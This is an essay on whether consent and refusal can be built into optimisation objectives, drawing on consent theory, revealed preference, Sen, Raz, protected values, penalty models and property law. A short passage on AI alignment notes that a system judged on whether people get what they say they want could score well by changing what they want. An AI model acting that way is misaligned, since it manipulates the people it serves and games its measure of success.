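# Can consent and refusal be represented within an optimisation objective?

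## What do consent and refusal do, and what does an optimiser do?

Consent is an act or state that makes it permissible for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. A patient who agrees to an operation gives consent, and so does a farmer who lets walkers cross her land. To refuse is to withhold or withdraw consent, which leaves the other person's act impermissible. An optimiser decides by giving each available option a number and picking the option with the highest number. Consent matters to optimisation when someone trying to bring about the best result needs another person's permission. A refusal seems to hold even when overriding it would produce a better result, and it is unclear whether a method that compares results can accommodate that.

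### What a yes changes

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave the effect of consent its best-known name, "moral magic". Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, an article on privacy law, quotes her examples of how consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". The physical act may be the same with or without consent, but what people owe each other differs. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compares consent to promising, since in both cases people alter rights and obligations by deciding to. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, points out that a promise places an obligation on the person who makes it, whereas consent gives a permission to the person who receives it.

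Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, explains consent with the example of a borrowed car. The owner has a right that nobody take the car, and everyone else owes her a duty not to take it. When she agrees to lend it to a friend, she temporarily waives her right against the friend, which removes the friend's duty. Philosophers call this ability to change rights and duties directly a normative power. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's 1986 definition, reproduced in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, says that consent is behaviour a person undertakes in the belief that it will change someone's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. The definition requires this belief, but it doesn't require that she aim to change rights or duties. For example, a visitor who walks into a park past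 a notice of its rules may know that entering binds her to them, even though she came only to enjoy herself.

Consent bears directly only on whether taking the car wrongs its owner, which is a separate question from whether taking it is wrong, all things considered. Renzo notes that even with the owner's consent, taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car that week. Keiser allows that a person may take a car without consent to drive a sick child to hospital, even if doing so wrongs the owner. Consent also supplies no reason to act, so a friend who is given permission to take the car has no more reason to go for a drive than before.

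Owens (2011), in *The possibility of consent*, argues that people have such a power because they have "normative interests", which are interests in controlling rights and obligations as such, beyond their interest in what others actually do. Renzo gives the example of an owner who offers a friend the car as a mark of friendship and doesn't care whether the friend ever drives it. The offer serves its purpose even if the friend never does. Renzo thinks Owens goes too far in making this the only function of consent, because people also consent to get things done, such as having a neighbour water the plants.

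Unlike consent, refusal does not change the other person's duties. The duty not to interfere exists before anyone speaks, and it remains whether the person says no or stays silent. Saying no only makes it harder for the other person to plead a misunderstanding. Withdrawing consent is different, because it restores a duty that the earlier yes had removed.

### When consent is valid

Consent has its moral effect only if it is valid, which means that the person giving it is informed, competent and uncoerced. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) gives the same conditions. If a farmer signs an agreement giving others access to her field, her signature does not release them from their duty to stay off it if she was delirious, signed because of a threat, or thought she was agreeing to a footpath when the agreement was for a lorry road.

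How much a person has to know is in dispute. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, set the bar low: she must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Solove wants more before he will call consent meaningful, including the ability to assess the costs and risks of agreeing, and he concludes that most of the consent that companies collect for the use of personal data is a fiction. The words themselves settle little. Enoch, in *Flawed Consent*, observes that saying "I hereby consent" is neither necessary, since people can consent tacitly, nor sufficient, since the consent may be flawed. (Whether consent that a person would have given, but has not, can do the same work is much more controversial.)

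### An attitude or a message?

Theorists have long disagreed about what a person must do to consent. On the mental-state view, she consents as soon as she adopts the right attitude, whether or not she tells anyone. Hurd takes that attitude to be intending that the other person do the act, while the legal theorist Larry Alexander takes it to be waiving any complaint about the act. On the behavioural view, she must also show the attitude in some way. Dougherty defends a version of this view on which consent always requires public behaviour and, when the stakes are high, actual communication.

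Hurd (2005) defends the mental-state view in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*. If consent changes duties because it is an exercise of autonomy, and an autonomous choice is a state of mind, then consent must be a state of mind too. She discusses an 1891 Massachusetts case in which a woman, standing in a line of newly arrived immigrants, held out her arm without realising that the doctor was about to vaccinate her. Anyone watching would have thought she was consenting. Hurd concludes that the doctor violated the woman's rights, and that his reasonable mistake excuses him but does not make the injection right.

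Dougherty considers the reverse situation. Two shy people each want to sleep with the other, but neither shows it. They go ahead, and one of them assumes that the other would object if unwilling. Dougherty counts the encounter as non-consensual, though much less bad than sex against someone's will. Intuitions about such cases differ, as he admits, so both sides have turned to analogies. Dougherty compares consent with releasing someone from a promise, which requires telling them. Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan compare it with abandoning property, which they say requires only a decision. Renzo objects that each side assumes what its analogy is supposed to prove. This seems right, because nobody who doubted that consent needs communication would have chosen promising as the model.

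Keiser proposes two duties where the others look for one. The first is not to act against a person's attitude, and the second is not to run an unjustified risk of doing so. Breaking the second duty wrongs her even if the act turns out not to go against her attitude. A consenting attitude removes the first wrong, and a signal of consent removes the second. The distinction matters in practice because a model can record a signal but can only estimate an attitude from evidence.

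### Consent, preference and benefit

What a person wants and what is good for her do not determine what she has consented to. The gap between consent and benefit is clearest in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* opens by asking why doctors should need a patient's consent when requiring it damages her health. The gap between consent and preference is narrower and easier to miss. Keiser at one point uses a deliberately simple theory on which a person consents to whatever she does not oppose, but concedes that it may be too simple, because people can prefer something without consenting to it and consent to something without preferring it.

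One invented case separates all three. Suppose that A wants to lay a path across B's field and could take any of three routes.

- The route by the stream would drain a wet corner and so do B's farm the most good.
- The route through the middle is the one B would most like to see, because she enjoys company. But she once promised her brother never to open it, and she will not authorise it, though she would be delighted if the council put a path there over her head.
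- The route along the hedge does nothing for her either way, and she finds it dull. It is the one she has agreed to.

A would build by the stream if he aimed at B's benefit, and through the middle if he aimed at giving her the path she would most enjoy, but he avoids wronging her only by building along the hedge. Her delight at the council's path shows that her preferences about where the path runs are separate from her preferences about what she permits. Her promise was about what she would authorise, so even if her full preferences include keeping it, that does not show that she prefers the hedge on balance. A model that records only where the path runs cannot distinguish a path she permits from one she merely likes.

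### What an optimiser does

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the standard form of an optimisation problem:

maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0.

Here x is the decision the optimiser controls. The objective function f gives each decision a number. The conditions on g and h are the constraints, and the decisions that satisfy all of them make up the feasible set. The solution is the feasible decision with the highest value of f.

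A constraint either admits an option or excludes it. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a man who gives up food with added sugar: the rule excludes some foods but doesn't rank the others. Within an objective, a gain on one count can make up for a loss on another. Modellers can often choose whether to put a value in the objective or in a constraint, and the choice affects the answer. A city planning its bus routes can let private firms maximise profit so long as they provide some service to poor neighbourhoods, or it can run a public service that maximises access within a budget. These models can produce very different routes, even though both include access and money.

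When results are uncertain, the usual objective is expected utility. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, and the expected utility of a decision is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(x) = Σ p(o | x) · u(o).

If a path is worth 12 to A in a dry year and 2 in a wet one, and one year in five is wet, its expected utility is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.

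In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that such numbers can be derived from an agent's preferences over gambles if those preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she prefers gamble A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers (independence). When all four conditions hold, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

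For example, A would most like a path across the field, followed by walking round by the road, as he does now, and would least like to have no way through. We assign the path a utility of 1 and no way through a utility of 0. A then chooses between the road for certain and a gamble that gives him the path with probability p and no way through otherwise. If he is indifferent when p is 0.6, the road has a utility of 0.6.

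The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 25 and subtracting 15 gives 10 for the path, 0 for the road and −15 for no way through, and these numbers represent the same preferences. So does any function a·u + b with a greater than zero. The theorem determines the utilities except for their scale and zero point.

The result shows only that A's choices fit a pattern that the numbers summarise, not that he is pursuing a quantity called utility. It doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so "a path" and "a path that B agreed to" may be one outcome or two. Because each person's scale is arbitrary, it also provides no way to compare A's gain with B's loss. Adding the two requires a common scale from another source.

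### The path across B's field

The rest of this section uses an example in which A wants to lay a path along the only possible route through a field. The path would benefit A by 10 and harm B by 4, and B says no. The 4 includes the effects on her crops and her quiet, but not her refusal. The example assumes that both figures are on the same scale, and the result depends on how they were converted to it. If the conversion had tripled B's figure, her loss would be 12 and the path would fail on the sum alone. There is no emergency, so A would wrong B by going ahead. B both objects and says so, so the mental-state and behavioural views agree that she has not consented.

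An optimiser that adds up gains and losses scores laying the path at 10 − 4 = 6 and leaving the field alone at 0, so it lays the path. It would do the same if B had said yes, or if nobody had asked her, because her answer is not part of the sum.

A model that represented consent properly would have to leave the field alone if B said no, even though the total would be 6 with the path and 0 without it. If B said yes, the model would have to make the path available without pushing A towards it. If the path were worth only 3 to A, the total would be −1, so B's yes would permit A to do something that was not worth doing. B's refusal could enter the model in at least six places.

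| B's no enters as | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| Evidence about B's utility | The estimate of her loss rises above 4 |
| A cost | The total becomes 10 − 4 − k, where k is a penalty for acting against a refusal |
| A constraint | "Lay the path" drops out of the feasible set |
| A feature of the outcome | "Path with consent" and "path against refusal" become two outcomes with separate places in the ranking |
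| A change in how B's loss counts | The total becomes 10 − 4w, where the weight w depends on her answer |
| A move by a second player | B has a decision of her own, and what A can achieve depends on it |

The evidence reading does not fit the example, which fixes B's loss at 4. When A knows that figure for certain, he learns nothing more about her loss from her refusal, yet he is still not permitted to lay the path. If her loss might instead be either 4 or 16, her refusal could reasonably raise the probability of 16. Once that probability passed one half, her expected loss would exceed 10 and the path would no longer be worth laying.

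## Is a person who refuses maximising something?

Reading B's refusal as evidence about her loss assumes that B is herself an optimiser, who compared the path with the field as it is and preferred the field. An economist would say that she has a reservation price, the smallest payment she would accept, and that she refuses an offer only because it is below that price. Suppose each unit in the example is worth £100, so the path would bring A £1,000 and cost B £400 in crops and quiet. If she cares about nothing else, her reservation price is £400, and any payment between £400 and £1,000 would leave both better off. If she turns down £700, her price must be higher than that, and something besides crops and quiet must matter to her.

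### The revealed-preference account

Revealed preference theory supports this view while assuming very little about B's mind. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, sets out the theory's definitions before attacking them. A person who chooses x when she could have had y reveals a preference for x, and her utility is a set of numbers that gives preferred options higher values. Suppose B's options are no path, a path screened by a hedge, and a bare path. She chooses no path whenever she can, and the screened path over the bare one. If we number the three options 2, 1 and 0, she always picks the available option with the highest number. The numbers would be the same whether she was protecting her peace, her late father's wishes or a colony of newts. As Sen says, a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist both count as maximising their own utility under these definitions.

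More generally, if B picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a finite set, and never picks x over y from one menu and y over x from another, some set of numbers will fit all her choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the research programme to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to free economics of quantities that nobody could observe. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices, and economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not yet seen.

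The theory fails if B refuses £700 on Monday and accepts £500 on Tuesday with nothing else changed, because no single reservation price fits both days. But an observer who may choose any utility function after the fact can always find one that fits her choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case, a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly the sequence of actions the person took. The claim that B has a reservation price is much narrower, since it requires that more money always makes the deal more attractive to her and that some finite sum is enough. Evidence against a reservation price is therefore not yet evidence against a utility function.

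Beck rejects revealed preference theory as an account of what preferences are, and describes two standard objections to it. The first is that choices do not reveal preferences unless the observer also knows what the chooser believes. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues in reply that the theorist needs mental states only to describe the options, and can still treat preference as a pattern in behaviour. The second objection is that if preferences are just patterns of choice, they cannot cause choices, so "she refused because she preferred to" explains nothing. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) argues that a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without citing causes.

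These replies are good enough for an economist who wants predictions. They help less with consent, because its validity depends on what the person understood. If B refused A a footpath because she thought he was planning a lorry road, her mistake matters to A even if he can predict her next answer perfectly.

A also could not learn what he may do from a correct utility function for B. Suppose he works out that her price is £700, lays the path while she is away and leaves £800 on the doorstep. B is better off than before by the ranking he inferred, but she has agreed to nothing and he has wronged her. He could use the theory to judge whether another offer is worth making.

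### Commitment

Sen objects that these definitions of preference and utility hide important differences, including the one between sympathy and commitment. A person who feels sick knowing that others are being tortured has sympathy, because their suffering lowers her own welfare. If she feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, she has a commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, shows that Sen defines commitment in two ways. The narrower definition covers choosing an act that the person believes will bring her less welfare than an available alternative. The wider one also includes a choice that happens to be best for her, provided she would have made it even if it had not been.

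B's promise to her brother never to open the middle of the field is a commitment in the narrower sense. Suppose that walkers' company would be worth £300 to her, more than any inconvenience, so that she would gain by authorising the path but still refuses. A ranking of her choices puts "no path" first, while a ranking of her welfare puts the path first. Sen objects that economists use one ordering to represent a person's choices, welfare and other things besides. He calls a person who has no use for such distinctions "a bit of a fool" in the passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

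A defender can include the promise in the ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes preferences to be overall comparative evaluations, which count everything the person cares about, so on his account B prefers keeping her word to having company. With a larger record of choices, the defender can also distinguish B from a neighbour who refuses because he hates noise, without making any claim about motives. If A offers to screen the path with a thick hedge, the neighbour may change his answer but B will not.

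This reply succeeds, but it changes the meaning of utility, which no longer measures how well B's life goes. A therefore cannot treat the utility he infers from her choices as a measure of harm to her in his sum. Peacock concludes that committed choices differ from others in the reason behind them, since they may raise, lower or not change the chooser's welfare. Someone can forecast B's answers without considering that reason, but must consider it to know what a path would do to her.

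### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Joseph Raz made a different objection in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He described Ann, who receives an investment offer late in the evening and has to answer by midnight. She is exhausted and has a rule against making important decisions in that state, so she turns the offer down. She has not judged its merits, because her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own assessment of them. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

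Excluding a reason differs from outweighing it. Suppose the benefit of an act has a weight of 10 and the case against it has a weight of 4. If a further consideration adds 7 to the case against, the total is 11 against 10 and the act is ruled out, but it would no longer be ruled out if the benefit rose to 12. If the further consideration instead excludes the benefit from the decision, raising the benefit to 12 or even 1,200 changes nothing. Raz thought that duties exclude reasons in this way. On his account, A's duty to stay off the field is both a reason against entering and a reason to leave some of A's own interests out of the decision.

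A defender of maximisation can treat Ann's rule as a good policy. If the decisions she makes when exhausted lose her £200 on average, while refusing costs her nothing, a maximiser would adopt the rule and follow it without reconsidering it each night. This explanation seems right about Ann, but it covers only exclusions that protect people from their own errors. Raz's other example is Colin, who promises his wife that he will decide about their son's schooling on the boy's interests alone. Colin must leave out his own convenience even if he is capable of weighing it.

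B's choices alone don't support the critic. Suppose B ignores any sum of money but would let an ambulance cross the field. She ranks an emergency crossing first, no path second, and a path with payment third, however large the payment. That ranking is consistent, and a revealed-preference theorist can accept it after giving up the assumption that she has a reservation price. The remaining dispute is about how B deliberates. If a utility function is meant to show how she decides, it misdescribes her, because it gives the money a weight in a comparison she never makes.

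### Values without a common measure

Both Sen's committed person and Raz's Colin know what to choose. A more direct threat to utility functions comes from choices in which neither option seems better but the two do not seem equal. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, defines incommensurable items as those that "lack a common measure", a phrase philosophers have used for several ideas. The main argument that such choices exist is the small-improvement argument. Suppose B can keep her field undisturbed, or accept the path together with £5,000, which would pay for a year's study abroad.

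1. She judges that neither option is better than the other.
2. The path with £5,050 is better than the path with £5,000.
3. The path with £5,050 is still not better than the undisturbed field.
4. If the field and the path with £5,000 were equally good, anything better than the second would also be better than the first.
5. So they are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

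Raz took such cases to show that the options are incomparable. Ruth Chang says they are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. Either way, B's preferences violate completeness, the decision-theoretic requirement that she prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A single utility function cannot represent her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

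Defenders of comparability dispute step 3. There may be a ranking that B has not discovered. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, suggests instead that "better than" may be vague, so that there is no definite answer about whether the field is better than the money, just as there may be no definite answer about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He concludes that the argument does not establish incomparability in the strict sense.

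For someone building a model, these explanations differ less than they seem to, because vagueness and incomparability both allow several utility functions where the standard theory requires one. Suppose one function values the field at 8, the path with £5,000 at 5 and the path with £5,050 at 6, while another values them at 5, 8 and 9. If B prefers an option only when both functions favour it, she prefers £5,050 to £5,000 but has no preference between the field and either sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, including utilities with several components and utilities that are intervals, and they cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences. Such a model sometimes fails to pick an option. Having no preference is also different from refusing, because B might reasonably answer yes or no.

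Raz and Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has written on the limits of markets, point to people who decline to compare at all. Raz observed that many people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave a spouse for a month, though they might accept a better-paid job that took them away for as long. Refusing to put a price on such a relationship is part of having it. Economists answer that people who take the job have made the trade-off in practice. That answer depends on treating absence for work and absence for cash as the same outcome. A ranking that separates them can record both responses, but its outcomes must then include how each absence came about.

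### Refusals that money does not move

A person may also be able to compare two things and still refuse to trade one for any amount of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Psychologists have looked for something similar by asking people about trade-offs. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use that name for values that resist trade-offs, especially with money. They propose that protected values come from rules about actions, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. On this account, a landowner might refuse to sell a wood to a logger even if she knew the trees would come down anyway.

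People also react strongly when someone proposes such a trade. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers presented participants with exchanges of sacred values for money. The participants responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", behaviour that reaffirms a person's own standards.

In a 2007 paper in *PNAS*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki studied the question in a real conflict, with several hundred participants from each of three groups: Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each participant read one version of a hypothetical peace deal that required a compromise over an issue such as land or the refugees' right of return. One version offered the compromise alone, another added a material benefit for the participant's own side, and a third had the enemy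 give up something it held sacred. Among participants who treated the issue as sacred, the added benefit increased outrage and support for violence, whereas the enemy's concession reduced them. Several of the same researchers, with Morteza Dehghani, reported a similar effect in 2010 among a minority of Iranians who had come to see their country's nuclear programme as sacred. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on the will to fight, likewise warns that attempts to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire.

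This response doesn't fit a reservation price. If B's only objection is that the offer is too low, raising it should bring her closer to agreeing and never make her angrier. However, the studies measured attitudes to imaginary deals, and nobody had to turn down real money. A defender of the maximising view can also count the insult of being bribed as part of the outcome, so that a larger payment brings a larger insult. A utility function can then fit the results, but only because it no longer treats the payment as simply a benefit.

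Other experiments suggest that protected values are less absolute than people say. In *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied beliefs such as that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting old-growth forest. Participants said that quantity made no difference, but they expressed protected values less often when the violation was smaller or less likely.

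The effect of probability matters because someone can refuse every price and still maximise expected utility. Suppose that B's utility is 1 if there is no path and 0 if there is one, plus x/(1 + x) for a payment of x thousand pounds. The money term approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no payment makes up for the path and B has no reservation price for it. If A offers her £10 to accept a small risk p of a path, she gains about 0.01 in utility for certain and loses p on average, so she should accept any risk below about 1 per cent. If she refused every such gamble, however small the risk and however large the payment, her choices would violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, and no utility function of their kind would describe them. Baron and Leshner's participants look more like the B who accepts small risks than the B who refuses them all.

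*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* points out that a protected good has no finite rate of exchange with other goods, so even one person of the second kind would be enough to upset a cost-benefit analysis based on willingness to pay.

Having a protected value does not make a person inconsistent either. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports an experiment with environmental scenarios that described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Participants with few protected values changed their choices with the wording, but those with strong ones did not. In that respect, the people who resisted trade-offs came closer to the consistency that revealed preference theory requires. Their protected values were also more often duties to act than prohibitions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protected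 value is essentially a refusal to take part.

### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine several of these criticisms in an argument about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. Much work in the field infers a reward or utility function from people's choices and then trains a system to maximise it. They object that a preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. If a system has data on B's refusal of the path but not on the promise she had made, it has little basis for predicting what she would say about a bench or a beehive.

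They suggest modelling a human decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty or beauty, combines those evaluations where she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. They concede that every representation has to trade expressiveness against tractability, and that reward functions are useful because they are compact. More broadly, they propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Such standards could include a duty to ask before acting, which even a perfect record of B's preferences does not contain.

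*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system partly creates the preferences the system is supposed to satisfy. A system judged only on whether people get what they say they want could therefore score well by changing what they want, and a yes obtained this way would look the same in the data as any other.

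## Can refusal be entered as a cost?

B's preferences do not include A's duty to respect her answer, so a modeller who wants her answer to count has to add that duty. The simplest way is to subtract the penalty k when A acts against her refusal, which gives the path a score of 6 − k. Since leaving the field alone scores 0, A lays the path whenever k is less than 6.

A penalty of 7 gives the right answers in the original example. If B refuses, the path scores −1 and A leaves the field alone. If she agrees, there is no penalty and the path scores 6. But suppose A takes a job on the far side of the field, and the path becomes worth 20 to him. If B still refuses, the path scores 20 − 4 − 7 = 9 and he builds it, although nothing about B or her answer has changed.

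### How large the penalty must be

The obvious remedy is a bigger penalty. Suppose no project open to A could produce a net gain above 500. A penalty of 1,000 then outweighs anything he could gain by overriding a refusal, so as long as he knows who has refused what, he chooses exactly as he would if B had a veto.

The match fails when A is unsure of B's answer. Suppose she leaves him a garbled voicemail, and let q be the probability that she said no. The expected penalty is kq, so the path's expected value is 6 − kq, which is positive when q is below 6/k. With k = 1,000, A goes ahead if the chance that she refused is below 0.6 per cent.

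A small tolerance for error may be reasonable, since people act all the time on messages they could have misheard. The problem is that the tolerance grows with the net gain. If the gain were 60, A would go ahead whenever the chance that B had refused was below 6 per cent. If it were 500, he would go ahead even when that chance was just under one half.

The penalty does give him a reason to check. Suppose ringing B back would settle the matter but lower his payoff by c. If he rings, he builds only if B says yes, and expects 6(1 − q) − c. If he doesn't ring, he expects 6 − kq. Ringing is better when (k − 6)q is greater than c. With k = 1,000 and q = 0.5%, he should ring if c is less than 4.97, so if c is 5 he builds without asking.

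The penalty's trigger also matters. If the modeller penalises A for acting against a spoken no, A can avoid the penalty by never asking. If the penalty is instead for acting without a yes, A incurs it whether B refuses or stays silent. This fits the morality of consent better, since B's silence does not release A from his duty. Even then, A may not know whether B understood the question or felt free to answer it. A planner who subtracts k for every refusal that anyone overrides will also override one refusal to prevent two others from being overridden, which the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a side constraint forbids.

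### An infinite penalty

If A will accept any finite penalty for a large enough gain, the modeller might make the penalty, k, infinite. This breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Here the outcomes are the path with B's permission, worth 6; the field left alone, worth 0; and the path against her refusal, worth 6 − k. With k = 1,000, the worst outcome is worth −994, and a gamble with a 99.4 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 per cent chance of the worst is worth 0, since 0.994 × 6 − 0.006 × 994 = 0. With an infinite k, a gamble with any chance of the worst outcome is worth minus infinity and one with no chance of it is worth 6, so no gamble is worth 0.

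As a result, A can no longer compare risks. Almost anything he does carries some chance of acting against somebody's refusal, since even on the road he might stray over a boundary. All these options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk of trespass scores the same as certain trespass.

The modeller can repair this by telling A to minimise the probability of overriding a refusal, and to compare other benefits only between options that tie. But then even a tiny difference in probability outweighs every other benefit. If one route to the hospital has a two-in-a-billion chance of crossing an objector's land and another has a one-in-a-billion chance, A must take the second, even if it is an hour slower. This rule would be unworkable for a planner whose every act might affect thousands of people, although a landowner can reject every gamble on her own field because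 only one field is at stake.

### Damages and vetoes in law

Lawyers have long had to choose between letting an owner block a transfer and making the taker pay for it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave the choice its standard terms. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it from its holder at a price she accepts. Under a liability rule, the taker needs no agreement from her if he pays a value set by a court or other public body, even if she would have demanded more. They add a third rule, inalienability, which forbids a sale even between willing parties. One house can fall under all three rules. A neighbour must buy it by agreement, the government may take it and pay compensation, and nobody may buy it from an owner who is drunk or incompetent.

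Under a property rule, A cannot build a path if B refuses. Under a liability rule, he can build it, pay her £400 for her losses and come out £600 ahead, because the path is worth £1,000 to him. The damages only move money between them, so the total gain is £600 whether he pays or not. But having to cover B's losses in full gives A an incentive to build exactly when a planner adding up gains and losses would, whether or not B consents.

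Steenberg Homes, a Wisconsin firm, treated a refusal in much this way. It had a mobile home to deliver, and the easiest route crossed Harvey and Lois Jacque's land. According to FindLaw's *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, the firm ploughed a path through their snow-covered field despite their "adamant protests". Quimbee's summary for law students, *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, adds that the firm received a $30 citation. When the couple sued, the jury awarded them $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, but the lower courts struck out the punitive award. The state's supreme court reversed them in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (Bablitch, 1997). According to Justia's summary of the ruling, nominal damages may support a punitive award for intentional trespass. If the firm had owed only the $30 citation and $1 in damages, crossing the field would have been cheap. The $100,000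 cannot be payment for the couple's loss, because the jury had put that at $1.

Calabresi and Melamed defend property rules on grounds of efficiency. Suppose a landowner says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. A court cannot tell whether he is bluffing or is attached to the place, so a liability rule may badly underpay him. A voluntary sale shows that the buyer values the plot more than the owner does, but a taker's willingness to pay the court's figure does not. They conclude that the law should require a voluntary sale where bargaining is easy.

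They use the same reasoning to explain why a thief should pay more than the value of what he stole, even if the police caught every thief. A fixed charge would let anyone turn a property rule into a liability rule at will, so the law adds what they call an "undefinable kicker" to the penalty. The kicker is the same as k, but they justify it by its effect on other cases, in which nobody can be sure of the values, rather than by anything A owes B. If B's loss were certainly £400 and nobody else would ever hear about the path, their argument would seem to give little reason to charge A more.

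When bargaining is expensive, liability rules are more efficient. They let people who value a right more than its holder does compel a transfer and pay damages. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) says this duplicates the outcome of a market. The case for property rules when bargaining is cheap is more controversial. *Optional Law in Property* notes that many later articles reject it and claim that more elaborate liability rules do better, while several property scholars reply that the examples in those articles are not about property law.

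These arguments rely on a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. (Calabresi and Melamed call this test Pareto optimality, a term economists usually keep for a situation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.) The path passes because A could pay B £500 and keep £500. It passes even if he pays her nothing, and whether or not she agrees to it.

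The test also depends on who holds the right at the start. Suppose Marshall, who likes silence, can afford at most £300 to buy it from his noisy neighbour Taney, but would want £700 to give it up if it were his by right. Taney values making noise at £500 in either case. If Marshall starts with the right, Taney's £500 cannot compensate him for losing it, so silence is efficient. If Taney starts with the right, Marshall's £300 cannot compensate him, so noise is efficient. Calabresi and Melamed accept that efficient outcomes vary in this way with the starting distribution of wealth. The test therefore cannot decide whose refusal counts, because somebody has to settle that before applying it.

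### When the best penalty is zero

A legislator also has to set the size of the penalty, and a consistent welfare maximiser would pick the size that makes total welfare largest. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach to crime in 1968, counting offenders' gains as well as the harm to others. Two years later, George Stigler asked what evidence there was that society puts a positive value on the pleasure of a murderer or an arsonist.

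Das Chaudhury, Rai and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare v. Consent*, turn Stigler's worry into a formal result about sexual harassment at work. In their model, a man with power over a woman's career decides whether to make her a proposal, which she then accepts or rejects. Every proposal is unwelcome. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no proposal | 0 | 0 |
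| She accepts | rm − w | G − λw |
| She rejects | −m | −λw |

Here w is the distress that accepting would cause her, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward he offers is worth r to her, the punishment for rejecting him lowers her payoff by 1, and m is the probability that he carries out either. His gratification is G. The penalty for making a proposal is λ, and he faces it only if she complains, which by assumption she does with probability w.

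She accepts when rm − w is at least −m, or equivalently when w is at most (1 + r)m. Suppose r is 0.5, m is 0.4 and w is 0.5. Accepting gives her 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and rejecting gives her −0.4. His threat has made accepting better for her than rejecting, so she says yes and ends up worse off than if he had never spoken.

Suppose a planner chooses λ to maximise a weighted sum of the two payoffs, averaged over many such pairs. Across the pairs, w is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and m from 0 to M, and each person knows the other's value. With M = 0.5, G = 0.4 and r = 0.5, a penalty below G/((1 + r)M), which is 0.53, deters nobody and only makes the men worse off, which the planner counts as a loss. Between 0.53 and G/(rM), which is 1.6, raising the penalty deters only proposals that would leave the woman worse off. Above 1.6, raising it also deters some proposals that would leave both people better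 off by their own judgement.

With no penalty at all, the women lose 0.03 on average and the men gain 0.15. If the planner weights them equally, no positive penalty does better. In general, where μ is the weight on the man's payoff, zero is the best penalty whenever

G > M × (1 − μ)/μ × (r⁴ + 4r + 4) / ((1 + r)(2 + r)²).

In the example the right-hand side is about 0.32. The most distressed woman who would accept a proposal suffers a cost of 0.75, so the man's gratification can be less than half of that and the planner will still choose not to punish him.

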